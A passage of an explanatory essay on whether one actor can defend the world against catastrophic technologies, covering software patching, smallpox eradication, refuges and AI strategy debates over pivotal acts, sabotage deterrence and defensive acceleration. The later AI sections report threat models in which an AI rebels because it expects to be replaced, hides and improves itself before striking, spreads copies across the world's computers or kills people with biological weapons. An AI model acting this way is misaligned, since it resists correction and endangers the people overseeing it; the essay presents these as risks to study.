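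*Replacing old devices* is the only complete remedy when the manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes, but the manufacturer can usually only ask customers to do it. In November, SonicWall urged customers to replace an older generation of its firewalls immediately, but each customer has to find the money and time. Microsoft instead extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, which protects people who keep their old computers but only postpones the problem.

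*Court-authorized removal* doesn't depend on the owner. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email program. Microsoft released fixes in March, but these did not remove malware already on the servers. In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete one hacking group's malware from hundreds of private servers in the United States without first asking the owners. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards.

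The operation achieved its narrow purpose, but the FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malware. Servers whose owners did nothing therefore remained vulnerable to further attacks. Going further would have meant changing systems the FBI did not run, which might have broken them, and an American warrant gave it no authority over servers abroad. The operation shows that a government can protect some people who take no action themselves, provided it has legal authority over their machines and the technical means to reach them.

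### Could a software attack devastate civilization?

No known software attack has come close to Bostrom's threshold. The most expensive was probably NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017. American officials put the damage at more than $10 billion. Bostrom's economic criterion is a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. World GDP is now about $120 trillion a year, so such a fall would mean a loss of at least $600 trillion, about 60,000 times the damage from NotPetya.

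Duration is the hardest part for an attacker to achieve. An attack that halved the world's output for a month would cost about $5 trillion, but the fall would have to last ten years to count as devastation. People can reinstall software, restore files from backups and do some of the work by hand in the meantime. To cause devastation, an attack would have to do damage that remains after the computers are working again. It might destroy, in many countries at once, equipment that takes years to replace, or interrupt food and water supplies for long enough to kill more than a billion people. Nobody has shown that a software attack could do either, though the possibility is hard to exclude. One flaw in a shared component such as wolfSSL could affect a great many systems at once, which is a reason for caution.

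Hold-outs are less dangerous in software patching than in DNA screening, because an unpatched web server mainly endangers its owner and the people whose data it holds. Criminals can also use it to attack others, but 96 percent coverage still prevents most of the harm.

The exceptions are computers where a single break-in could lead to devastation from a pathogen or nuclear weapons. An intruder might steal the design of a dangerous pathogen, disable the lock on a DNA synthesizer or interfere with a system that warns of nuclear attack. A bank can accept a small chance of a breach each year and insure against the loss, but a laboratory with instructions for a pathogen that could kill billions cannot. It may be safer to keep those files off any network than to rely on every fix arriving in time.

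## Defenses that one capable actor could supply for everyone

To protect everyone, a single actor would need a defense that also covers people who do nothing, and most defenses don't. A laboratory can take its files off the network without asking anyone, but that protects only its own files. SecureDNA gives its screening software away, though DNA suppliers can decline to run it. A foundation could buy air filters for every school in a country, but the schools would have to keep replacing them.

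This suggests that a defense is within one actor's power only if it works without anyone else's consent, money or upkeep. The actor can be a state, a company or a foundation, and it can spend whatever it likes. A state powerful enough to coerce the others could act without their consent, but its defense would then depend on its power over them as well as on the technology.

A defense can also come close to passing if it needs permission from only a few governments. If each government has an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing, as in the earlier example of 190 states, a defense that needs one government's permission will probably get it, and one that needs ten has about a 60 percent chance. Five kinds of defense seem to come closest.

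### A shield over people who do nothing

Asteroid defense is the clearest case in which one capable actor could protect everyone. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article in Resources, describes a scenario in which astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. Engineers know several ways to change its orbit, and one successful attempt would be enough. The article argues that a single country would have good reason to pay for the whole mission, so the only real limit is whether the engineering works. The Richmond Fed also uses asteroid defense as its example of a best-shot good, because one interception protects everyone.

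The incentive remains strong even if the impact is unlikely. Suppose an asteroid has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is about 34,000 American lives. At $10 million per life, the United States would gain from spending up to $340 billion to remove the risk, even if it counted only American lives.

The technology was first tested in September 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos was no threat to the Earth, and a larger asteroid or a shorter warning would be much harder to deal with. But nobody outside the project had to install or maintain anything.

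Other countries might still want a say in deflecting an asteroid. Too weak a push could move the point of impact from one country to another, and a state that can steer asteroids away from the Earth could in principle steer one toward it. These are good reasons to consult other governments, but the deflection would work without their agreement.

Missile defense is a doubtful case because human attackers, unlike asteroids, can respond to the defense. Caparrós and Finus's *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* lists a missile shield as a best-shot good, along with asteroid protection and a cure for AIDS. The label fits the invention of a shield or a cure, but patients still have to receive the cure, and an interceptor still has to be within reach of the missile.

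An interceptor on the ground protects a limited area, so a worldwide shield would need bases in many countries, and any of their governments could refuse. Interceptors in orbit would need no host country, but they keep moving, so only a few would be near a given launch. The actor supplying the defense would also have to keep replacing them, though it could do that without another government's permission.

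More importantly, an attacker can launch more missiles. If the shield has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each missile, it has only a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten in a salvo, and there may never be enough interceptors to cover the sky. An attacker can also do without missiles. In the "easy nukes" scenario, someone would drive the bomb to the target. Even a perfect missile shield would therefore do little to protect against the apocalyptic residual.

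AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* gives more examples of goods that depend on a single best effort, including knowledge, stopping an outbreak at its source, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Stopping an outbreak at its source protects the whole world, but the team needs access to the place where it began. Containment is also much harder if an attacker starts several outbreaks at once. If there are ten outbreaks and the team has a 90 percent chance of containing each, its chance of containing them all is 35 percent, the same as the missile shield's chance of complete success.

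Geoengineering could affect everyone without anyone else's consent, so Bostrom advises against developing forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. A vaccine designed to spread from person to person would have the same problem, since it would treat billions of people who never agreed to it, and it could mutate as it spread. The power to change everyone's surroundings without their consent is useful for defense, but it is also much of what makes a black ball dangerous. A technology that gave this power to one responsible government would be worth having only if others could not get it.

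### Paying for protection where it is weakest

When a defense is only as strong as its weakest part, a rich country can try to strengthen that part itself. Caparrós and Finus show that if countries differ and no money changes hands, no agreement to do more than they would do separately is stable, though well-designed payments can make some agreements stable. Caparrós and Finus leave in-kind help out of their model because it basically turns a weakest-link good into one where contributions add up.

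In the earlier example of five countries, the fifth limited all of them to a protection level of 0.2 or below. Suppose one of the four stronger countries could do the work inside the fifth at its own low cost. Its best choice would then be to raise the fifth country's level to 0.8, even if it had to pay the full cost, and the other three would match that level. The paying country's net benefit would rise from 0.18 to 0.48. Under these assumptions, one self-interested country could solve the whole problem, as long as the fifth country let its workers in.

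The best historical test of this idea is the eradication of smallpox. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives the condition for success. If p1 to pN are the shares of people immune in each of N countries, and pc is the share at which the disease dies out, eradication requires

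min(p1, p2, …, pN) ≥ pc

Vaccination is therefore a threshold defense within each country and a weakest-link defense between countries. Every country could leave some people unvaccinated, but none could fall below the threshold.

Two inventions made this much easier. The first was a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, which Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, suggests may have mattered more than anything else. Much of the early supply was bad, and fewer than a tenth of the samples were acceptable when the WHO started testing. Two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Canada, tested batches from producers around the world. *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme*, a chapter of the official history, reports that the share that passed rose from 36 percent in 1967 to 95 percent in 1976.

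The other was the bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. Wyeth Laboratories developed it and waived its patent fees for any manufacturer that supplied only the WHO. According to American Medical News (2009), a vaccinator now needed only vials of vaccine, saline to mix it with, two plastic tubes for clean and used needles, and a pot to boil the needles in every night. Vaccinators stopped using alcohol and cotton swabs, and wiped an arm with a damp cloth if it was caked with dirt.

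The WHO first asked countries to vaccinate 80 percent of their people, then 100 percent. In some places smallpox still persisted among people the vaccinators had missed. The WHO then told countries to search for outbreaks and concentrate vaccination where the disease was spreading. This greatly reduced the number of people vaccinators had to reach, but searchers now needed access to every place where an outbreak might be.

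### Who paid for smallpox eradication

The Center for Global Development puts the cost of the 1967 to 1979 smallpox campaign at $98 million from international donors and $200 million from endemic countries. Donated vaccine was a small part of that cost. Twenty-seven countries gave the WHO 465 million doses, valued at less than two cents each, and 298 million of them came from the Soviet Union. India, Bangladesh and Indonesia made their own vaccine.

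One rich country could have paid for the entire campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 1968 the United States was spending $140 million a year to keep the disease from returning, and the whole campaign cost about two years of that spending. The U.S. program in 20 countries of West and Central Africa cost $15 million, or 39 days of it. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that for the world as a whole the benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

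The smallpox campaign still nearly ran out of money. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, quotes a February 1976 memorandum by Donald Henderson, who led the campaign. The only known smallpox left was in Ethiopia, and he wrote that "we simply don't have the money" to continue there beyond April or May. The previous July, the staff had estimated that they would need $1.56 million for 1976 on top of the WHO's regular budget, and they had $345,000. Dozens of governments could easily have covered the gap. Barrett points out that, in theory, this kind of assistance should not have suffered from free riding. The most likely explanation is that each government preferred that another one pay, as happens with best-shot goods that have several capable suppliers.

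### Why the campaign needed consent

By 1973 the disease was endemic in only five countries. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977.

Barrett's model shows why the last countries to eliminate a disease may have the least reason to do so. By then, other countries' efforts have already reduced the risk of importing the disease, and most of the remaining benefit goes to the rest of the world. Suppose finishing the job costs the last country $100 million, and the disease costs it $2 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, ending that loss is worth $40 million, so the country would rather live with the disease. But if the United States saves $140 million a year once the disease is gone, eradication is worth $2.8 billion to it, so it should be willing to pay the full $100 million.

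Ethiopia was somewhat like this. The local strain of smallpox was mild, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem there. According to an account Cohen quotes, the government had "absolutely no interest" in eradication. It agreed to a vaccination program only after a senior Austrian physician close to the Emperor intervened.

Other governments wanted eradication, but on their own terms. According to *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, India generally did not let WHO employees take charge of smallpox operations in eastern districts on its international borders. In West Africa, consent could lapse when a government changed, and the 18 countries in the program had 23 changes of government within four years.

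Individuals could refuse too. In Bangladesh, some vaccinators dragged women and children out from under beds and from behind doors. "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors," one epidemiologist recalled. Cohen also cites a historian's view that officials generally used organized compulsion with great care and only after broad political agreement. The teams could enter those houses only because the government let them work in the country.

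Smallpox eradication therefore fails the test on consent, even though one donor could have paid for it. Resources doubts that it would succeed today, because Somalia's government fell in 1991 and left nobody to provide the help the campaign received in 1977. Smallpox was also fairly easy to eradicate because the virus could not start another chain of infection by itself once the last one was broken, whereas a person who wanted to cause an epidemic could wait for the vaccinators to leave. A government that admits foreign vaccinators for a few years may also not admit foreign inspectors forever.

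### Protection that people want anyway

An inventor does not have to persuade anyone if the protection is cheap and useful enough. People adopt a device when their own benefit exceeds its price plus the trouble of using it. Suppose the benefit varies evenly across the population, from nothing to $100 a year. If the price and trouble together amount to $50 a year, half of the population will adopt the device. At $20, 80 percent will, and at $1, 99 percent.

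How cheap the defense has to be depends on how it works. A threshold defense that needs 75 percent coverage would succeed at $25 in this example. In a weakest-link defense, as Varian shows, the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the result. Somebody in this population gets no benefit, so the defense fails at any price above zero, and even a free device fails if it is a nuisance.

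Web encryption is a good example of how widely one actor can supply a defense. A website needs a certificate to encrypt its connections with visitors, and owners used to have to buy one and install it by hand. In late 2015 the American nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free. By its own published figures, the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020. At the end of that period, it had 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.4 million.

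Let's Encrypt had help from Google, whose Chrome browser began to label all unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018, which gave their owners another reason to switch. Nearly a fifth of page loads still had no encryption in 2020. Each certificate lasted only 90 days, so the protection depended on Let's Encrypt continuing its work and on the sites' software renewing the certificates. In terms of the test, one actor removed most of the cost but still relied on other people's consent and upkeep. It succeeded because consenting was easy and the upkeep was mostly automatic.

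According to 2018 work on malicious uses of AI, a single well-coordinated organization, such as a research laboratory or a startup, can adopt some defenses as soon as they are practical and affordable. Governments and large companies, which have the most to lose, would then use them too. Small businesses, poor states and individuals mostly won't, so they need protection that is built into technology they already use or available at a very low price. Providing that takes regulation, a large technology company or a nonprofit willing to give the defense away. A firm that controls a bottleneck, such as a big email provider with a good spam filter, can protect its customers without their doing anything, but only while they remain customers.

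This distinction offers some hope about attackers who have to break into a weapons laboratory. The worst such attacks are plausibly also the least likely, because the owners of the most dangerous facilities will be among the first to adopt new defenses. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can make the weapon at home.

### Taking away an ingredient

Nobody can build a weapon if they can't get one of the materials it requires. Bostrom calls restricting access to materials a great way to reduce some threats, though it can't work for something as common as glass.

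Removing an ingredient works best when the ingredient is rare and has few owners. In 1994 the United States compensated Kazakhstan for about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and flew it out of the country. Over the next two decades, the United States also bought reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium. Each deal needed one government's consent, and once the uranium was gone, nobody had to guard it at its old location.

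But a buyer can only remove what an owner is willing to sell. Other states kept their uranium, and anyone with an enrichment plant can make more, which high prices would encourage. Bostrom suggests that the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive, but he does not expect anyone to bring that about.

A defender could also change the ingredient so that the attack physically fails. Suppose a chemist in the "easy nukes" world discovered an additive that made glass useless for bombs. If every factory adopted it and people replaced 3 percent of the world's glass each year, 22 percent of the old glass would still be around after 50 years, and a bomber needs only two sheets. An additive would help much more in something people use up quickly, such as fuel or a laboratory chemical, because the old supply would be gone within a few years. But every manufacturer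 would still have to use it, including those in countries that did not require it.

Eradicating smallpox also removed an ingredient, because nobody can now collect the virus from a patient. But the United States and Russia officially keep samples, and a skilled person could eventually build the virus from synthetic DNA. Countries also stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone, so most people today have no immunity. The WHO kept about 100 million doses in reserve, enough for roughly one person in 44 at the time. Eradication ended natural smallpox, but it left the world more exposed to anyone who brings the virus back.

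### Refuges

A refuge is a place where a group of people could survive a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone else. It passes the test more easily than any other defense against human attackers, since a state can build, fund and run one on its own land without involving anyone abroad. The at-least-one formula also favors the defender here, because five independent refuges, each with even odds of surviving, would give a 97 percent chance that at least one did. The refuges would have to differ from one another, though, because if all five used the same air filter, a pathogen that got through it would get into all of them.

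Refuges could be fairly small. Hanson has suggested that around a hundred people living near one another might be enough to keep humanity going. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked whole island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. Together these countries have about 33 million people, or 0.4 percent of the world's population. They already have farms, hospitals and factories, so survivors there would have far more to rebuild civilization with than survivors in a bunker.

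The philosopher Nick Beckstead has questioned how much a purpose-built refuge would add, since submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already serve as refuges of a kind. Many catastrophes would leave enough survivors without any refuge, and some others would kill even the people inside one. If he is right, a new refuge is useful only in a fairly narrow range of disasters. A deliberately released pathogen is probably in that range, because it could reach islands and submarines in port through ordinary travel, but a sealed shelter could keep it out.

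People who enter such a shelter after hearing about an outbreak may already be infected, particularly if the pathogen spreads for months before causing symptoms. The shelter would therefore need a permanent crew, and each new group would have to spend a long time in quarantine before joining. The occupants would also need somewhere to go afterwards. Most viruses would disappear once there was no one left to infect, but mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water, and then the shelter would have to feed its occupants indefinitely.

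Large shelters may also alarm other states, because a government that could keep many of its own people alive through a nuclear war or an epidemic might look as if it were planning to start one. A small refuge that holds people of several nationalities would be less threatening.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance this century of an attack that would cause extinction if there were no refuges. If the refuges have a 90 percent chance of surviving such an attack, and the survivors then have a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, the refuges reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.55 percent. That would be a very large benefit for one government to fund. The chance of devastation would remain 1 percent, because nearly everyone outside the refuges would still die.

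### What an AI limited to science could add

New inventions could make some of these routes easier, and AI might speed them up. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "STEM AI" to mean a system that works only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would train it on technical problems and keep it away from information about people, to make it less able to predict or manipulate them. Today's leading models learn from human writing, so they are not STEM AI, even if they are good at science.

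A STEM AI could plausibly help with all five routes. It might find a way to deflect a larger asteroid, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, a cheaper germicidal lamp, a harmless substitute for a dangerous ingredient, or a shelter that recycles its own air and food. It could be especially useful if its users asked for defenses that need fewer participants because, as with the 190 states, removing the need for the last few can do far more good than any improvement to a defense that still requires everyone.

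The smallpox campaign suggests the limits of this kind of help. A STEM AI might have designed the heat-stable vaccine and the needle years earlier, but it could not have interested the Ethiopian government in using them. It would have been particularly bad at trying, because such a system is deliberately kept ignorant of people. Much of what held the campaign back was a lack of money. Henderson's teams ran short of funds for gasoline and vehicle repairs, and staff often went unpaid for long periods.

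Hubinger grants that a STEM AI couldn't do jobs that depend on understanding people, such as running a company. Its developers could leave such work to other systems or human negotiators, but persuading governments would then be as slow and uncertain as it is now. A STEM AI could also work on weapons as readily as on defenses if asked, since the technical problems are much the same. So its owner would have to control who used it, and the defenses would have to spread faster than the dangerous discoveries.

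### The routes compared

| Route | Who must act | Who can refuse | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | One space agency | Nobody, in practice | People at a new point of impact if the push is too weak |
| Missile shield | One state, continuously | Any host country for ground bases | Targets of large salvos, and of bombs that arrive by other means |
| Protection paid for where it is weakest | A donor, local staff and each host government | Any host government, and many residents | Potentially everyone, if one country stays out |
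| Protection that people want anyway | An inventor, then every user | Every user | Those who don't adopt it, and everyone else if the defense is weakest-link |
| Removing or changing an ingredient | A buyer and every owner or manufacturer | Any owner or manufacturer | Potentially everyone, if enough of the ingredient remains |
| Refuges | One state or foundation | Nobody abroad | Everyone outside |

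## One actor stopping the danger, or many defending themselves

A refuge doesn't stop people outside it from building the weapon, and someone buying up uranium can get it only from willing sellers. A powerful enough actor could stop everyone else from acquiring or using the dangerous technology, whether they agree or not.

### Imposing stabilization by force

The dominant superpower that Bostrom mentions might impose stabilization faster than governments could negotiate it. States can take decades to reach an agreement, and by the time one reluctant government is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War, the two superpowers managed only limited disarmament, even though both accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons.

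A superpower dominant enough to ban a weapon worldwide would already be exercising a weak form of global governance, so it is hard to call the ban a technical defense. The superpower would have to enforce the ban for as long as anyone remembered how to build the weapon, whereas deflecting an asteroid doesn't depend on other people's compliance.

Technical and political power can partly replace each other. An actor with unlimited technical power would need no allies, and a ruler the whole world obeyed would need no new technology. Any real attempt to stop the danger would take some of both. It would also create what Bostrom calls a single point of failure, because if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

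The United States had something like this advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. This restraint looks wise in hindsight, because a preventive war would have killed a great many people to avert a nuclear war that has not happened so far. But it also shows that an actor with the power to stop others may choose not to.

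### The argument for acting first

Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI will make restraint of this kind fatal. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and with the more capable systems that AGI might go on to design. By a "pivotal act" they mean a single actor's use of powerful AI to remove the danger from later systems, typically by preventing anyone else from building them. The argument has four premises:

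1. *Attack is easier than defense* in at least one area, and the attacker chooses the area.
2. *The capability spreads.* Once one group has AGI, others will get it too unless somebody stops them.
3. *The first to attack wins*, before anyone can respond or retaliate.
4. *Defenders are slower or more constrained* than attackers, even if their AI is just as good.

If all four are true, waiting for a hostile system to appear means losing to it, so somebody with good intentions has to act before it exists.

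Eli Tyre relies most on the first premise. Herd (2024) quotes Tyre's conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* and calls Tyre's version of the argument more systematic than his own. Tyre thinks a pivotal act is necessary if the decisive technology favors either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people can develop it cheaply or quietly.

Intelligence matters because greater numbers may not make up for a lack of it. Suppose two AIs fight with drones, and one scores 100 on some scale of intelligence while the other scores 150. If the weaker AI can win with twice as many drones, a large group of ordinary systems could restrain one brilliant one. If it would need a thousand times as many, the group probably couldn't. Cost matters because governments can ban things that are expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons strongly favor the attacker, for example, but the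 difficulty of making them has helped keep them rare.

Tyre expects both conditions to hold, because an attacker can search every possible weapon for one that meets them. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and defense has an independent 90 percent chance of being ahead in each. The chance that it is ahead in all ten is 35 percent. Tyre adds that every few months, new inventions would make it uncertain again whether defense is ahead. If defense has the same independent 35 percent chance in each of three generations of technology, the chance that it stays ahead throughout is about 4 percent.

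Herd treats the second and third premises as decisive. He assumes that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its owners tell it. The danger then comes from the owners, because any of them could order an AI to hide, improve itself and strike first. Herd compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma that a growing number of players play only once. He thinks the worst people have an advantage, since more ethical people will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

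Under the at-least-one formula, the risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. If each has a 1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the risk is about 9 percent a year with nine owners and 63 percent with a hundred. Herd grants that the nine nuclear states are in a similar position and have survived. Their record is much better than a 1 percent annual risk would predict. Since 1949 they have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 state-years in total without using one in war, and the chance of that at 1 percent a year would be less than 1 percent. But nuclear states expect retaliation, and Herd's third premise is that a first strike with AI would leave nobody able to retaliate.

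Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also thinks attack has the advantage, but gives the fourth premise more weight than the others do. People may not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to let it do what defense requires, and responsible owners will be reluctant to use it aggressively. According to Herd, the attack that most concerns Byrnes is a hostile AGI setting off a nuclear war, which would require no new weapon.

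Byrnes sees three ways out. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, people could let a friendly AGI defend them without keeping the ability to correct it, or the world could build an enormous defense system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely. The second is especially uncomfortable because the defense against an uncontrolled AGI would be another AGI that people can't control.

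### Does the first attack win?

One of Herd's readers noticed that his premises are in tension. If a first attack is enough to win, a well-meaning actor could use the same means to stop the spread of AGI, so a pivotal act should be feasible. If nobody can stop the spread, a successful attacker will soon face new rivals, so the first attack was not enough to win. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be bloody, so good people may put it off until somebody worse attacks first. This resolves the tension, but it makes willingness the main obstacle to stopping the spread, as it was for the United States in the 1940s.

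After these discussions, Herd hoped for something closer to a treaty. The first groups to control AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it together with as little force as possible, and share the benefits to win other governments' support. He thinks a handful of governments with AGI could coexist for a time, though not indefinitely.

One difficulty with the first premise is that attackers can choose their method and still lose. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and failed to conquer it. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre answers that aggressors usually want to take territory or wealth, which limits the weapons they can use. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to annihilate Ukraine if that were all it wanted. The historical record is therefore more reassuring about conquerors than about the "apocalyptic residual",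 the actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Defenders can also switch to another defense when a weapon defeats the one they use. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares this to replacing oil. If the price of oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer can switch to $150 worth of vegetable oil, so its costs rise by only half. In the same way, a defender who can switch to the next best defense loses less to a new weapon. But switching can still require great sacrifice, as in "easy nukes", where the next best defense was to abandon the cities.

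O'Keefe considers the balance between attack and defense a crux in the debate about whether humanity could defend itself against a misaligned AGI, one whose aims conflict with people's. In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, one participant asks why anyone should assume that the attacker's advantage is infinite. If a hostile system can match a hundred times its own computing power, the defenders are safe as long as hostile systems control less than about 1 percent of the total, whereas with an infinite advantage even the smallest hostile share would be a danger. The participant concedes that hostile superintelligences might still destroy the world, but not if they are completely outmatched.

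Another participant doubts that the defenders would be independent. The most powerful AGI could copy itself until it ran on most of the world's computers, and if its developers had failed to align it, all the copies would have the same fault. Separately built systems might also be misaligned for the same reason. In either case, the systems expected to defend against an attacker could become attackers themselves.

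*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the possibility that the first hostile AI would be weak. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might rebel despite poor odds, because waiting would mean certain defeat. A weak AI might also rebel because it wants something less than control of the world or because it overestimates its abilities. A failed attempt would do less damage than a successful one and would warn everyone else, giving defenders time that, according to the argument for acting first, they won't have.

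But the same work supports the fourth premise. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI that follows orders acts for people and companies that must obey the law, so it might not be allowed to break into a hostile AI's computers. Courts can grant exceptions, as one did for the FBI's malware removal in 2021, but that operation began about a month after Microsoft had released its fixes. Needing that much time and a court's permission would put a defender at a disadvantage against an attacker who can act immediately.

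### The harm in planning to shut down rivals

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware. Long before that point, the company will probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who did not believe they were possible. Governments could then regulate the whole industry. Critch thinks the argument for such a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the company has to do everything itself.

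He also thinks the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate that, and these people will find it hard to work with outsiders. As the company grows, employees with ordinary opinions start to look like possible traitors. If the company obtains a powerful weapon, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody else catches up. And because employees change jobs, competitors will hear of the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to get ahead.

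These costs could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent if nobody plans a forcible shutdown. If the company's plan speeds up the race enough to raise that chance to 40 percent, and then averts a fifth of the catastrophes, the remaining risk is 32 percent, slightly higher than if the company had made no plan.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, preferably ones that do less collateral damage than explosives, but he objects to AI companies planning to use them. Governments would have more legitimacy but would need time to agree, so his alternative depends on a reasonably long interval between the first convincing demonstration and the first system that could do irreparable harm.

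### Rivals can strike first too

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that any state would manage to dominate the others. Its rivals would be in danger whether it lost or kept control of a very powerful AI, so they would sabotage the project before finding out which. Spies could tamper with the training data, hackers could interfere with cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort a government could fire missiles at the data centers. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred the nuclear powers, and they think it already exists.

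Protecting a project against sabotage would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

The usual asymmetry between one attacker and universal defense reverses when a state tries to dominate the world with AI. The state has to protect every building, cable and employee its project depends on, while its rivals need only one successful attack. The ease of destruction therefore favors restraint, but it also lets any capable rival block a project, even one that would have made everyone safer.

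Barnett and Scher point out that the threat works only if rivals can detect a forbidden project and respond within its "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. If breaking out takes six months and the rivals need eight to notice and act, they will be too late to stop it. Each project's security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for foreign governments to observe the project and sabotage it. Detection may be possible while training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but it would become much harder if a few hundred were enough.

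Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make the standoff more stable by agreeing on what counts as a provocation, putting data centers far from cities, and letting inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services are harmless. So even without a treaty, deterrence needs a fair amount of cooperation.

It also does nothing about people who can't be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping the technology out of terrorists' reach. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect data centers to check that the chips are still there, and have manufacturers program chips to shut down outside approved areas. AI companies would guard their most dangerous models against theft. This resembles DNA screening in that few firms make the chips, so governments can find the suppliers. But a stolen or published model can be copied without limit, and controls on new chips don't remove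 the ones people already own.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different approach in 2023, which he calls defensive acceleration. People would invest heavily in technologies that protect against the misuse of powerful AI, such as clean indoor air, rapid vaccines and secure software, instead of trying to keep that AI in a few hands. A major attraction of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to dominate anyone else. It is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but puts more emphasis on building defenses and less on holding anything back.

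In 2025 Buterin used the idea to criticize *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. In one of its endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the forecast lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argued that a world where AI can design such weapons should also have much better ways to detect and block them.

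Defenders would make progress too, which is a good objection to any forecast in which only the attacker does. But the objection is more convincing for inventing defenses than for installing them. An AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but fitting it in every school would still take years. An attacker needs to build only one weapon, so faster research could help the attacker sooner even if it eventually helps defenders more.

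Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are pessimistic for another reason. If advanced AI spreads to everyone, it will reach some people whom threats can't deter, so defenders will have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. They call this a very strong requirement, and expect biological weapons in particular to remain much easier to make than to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues agree about biological weapons, and think attackers also have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators often can't interrupt service to update their software.

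The requirement that defense succeed in every area is too strict if taken literally. Defense has to succeed only where an attack could devastate civilization. It can fail where a successful attack does limited damage, as it often does against burglars. If there are three areas where an attack could be devastating, and defense has an independent 90 percent chance in each, it has a 73 percent chance of succeeding in all of them, compared with 35 percent if there are ten. But nobody can list those areas in advance, and the vulnerable world hypothesis largely concerns the ones that nobody has discovered yet.

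Barnett and Scher allow that defensive acceleration could avert some risks, especially in combination with strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials. They treat it as one hope for a world in which governments regulate AI lightly, and rate the dangers of that world alongside three others:

| Approach | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
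| US project to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Ability to halt AI worldwide, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher favor the last approach. Dominance rates well on misuse and badly on everything else because a single project can keep AI away from terrorists, but it alarms other states and concentrates power in whoever runs it. The halt avoids these problems because states agree to it, but needing their agreement brings back the hold-out problem, since every country with enough chips to build a dangerous system would have to take part.

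### More than one balance

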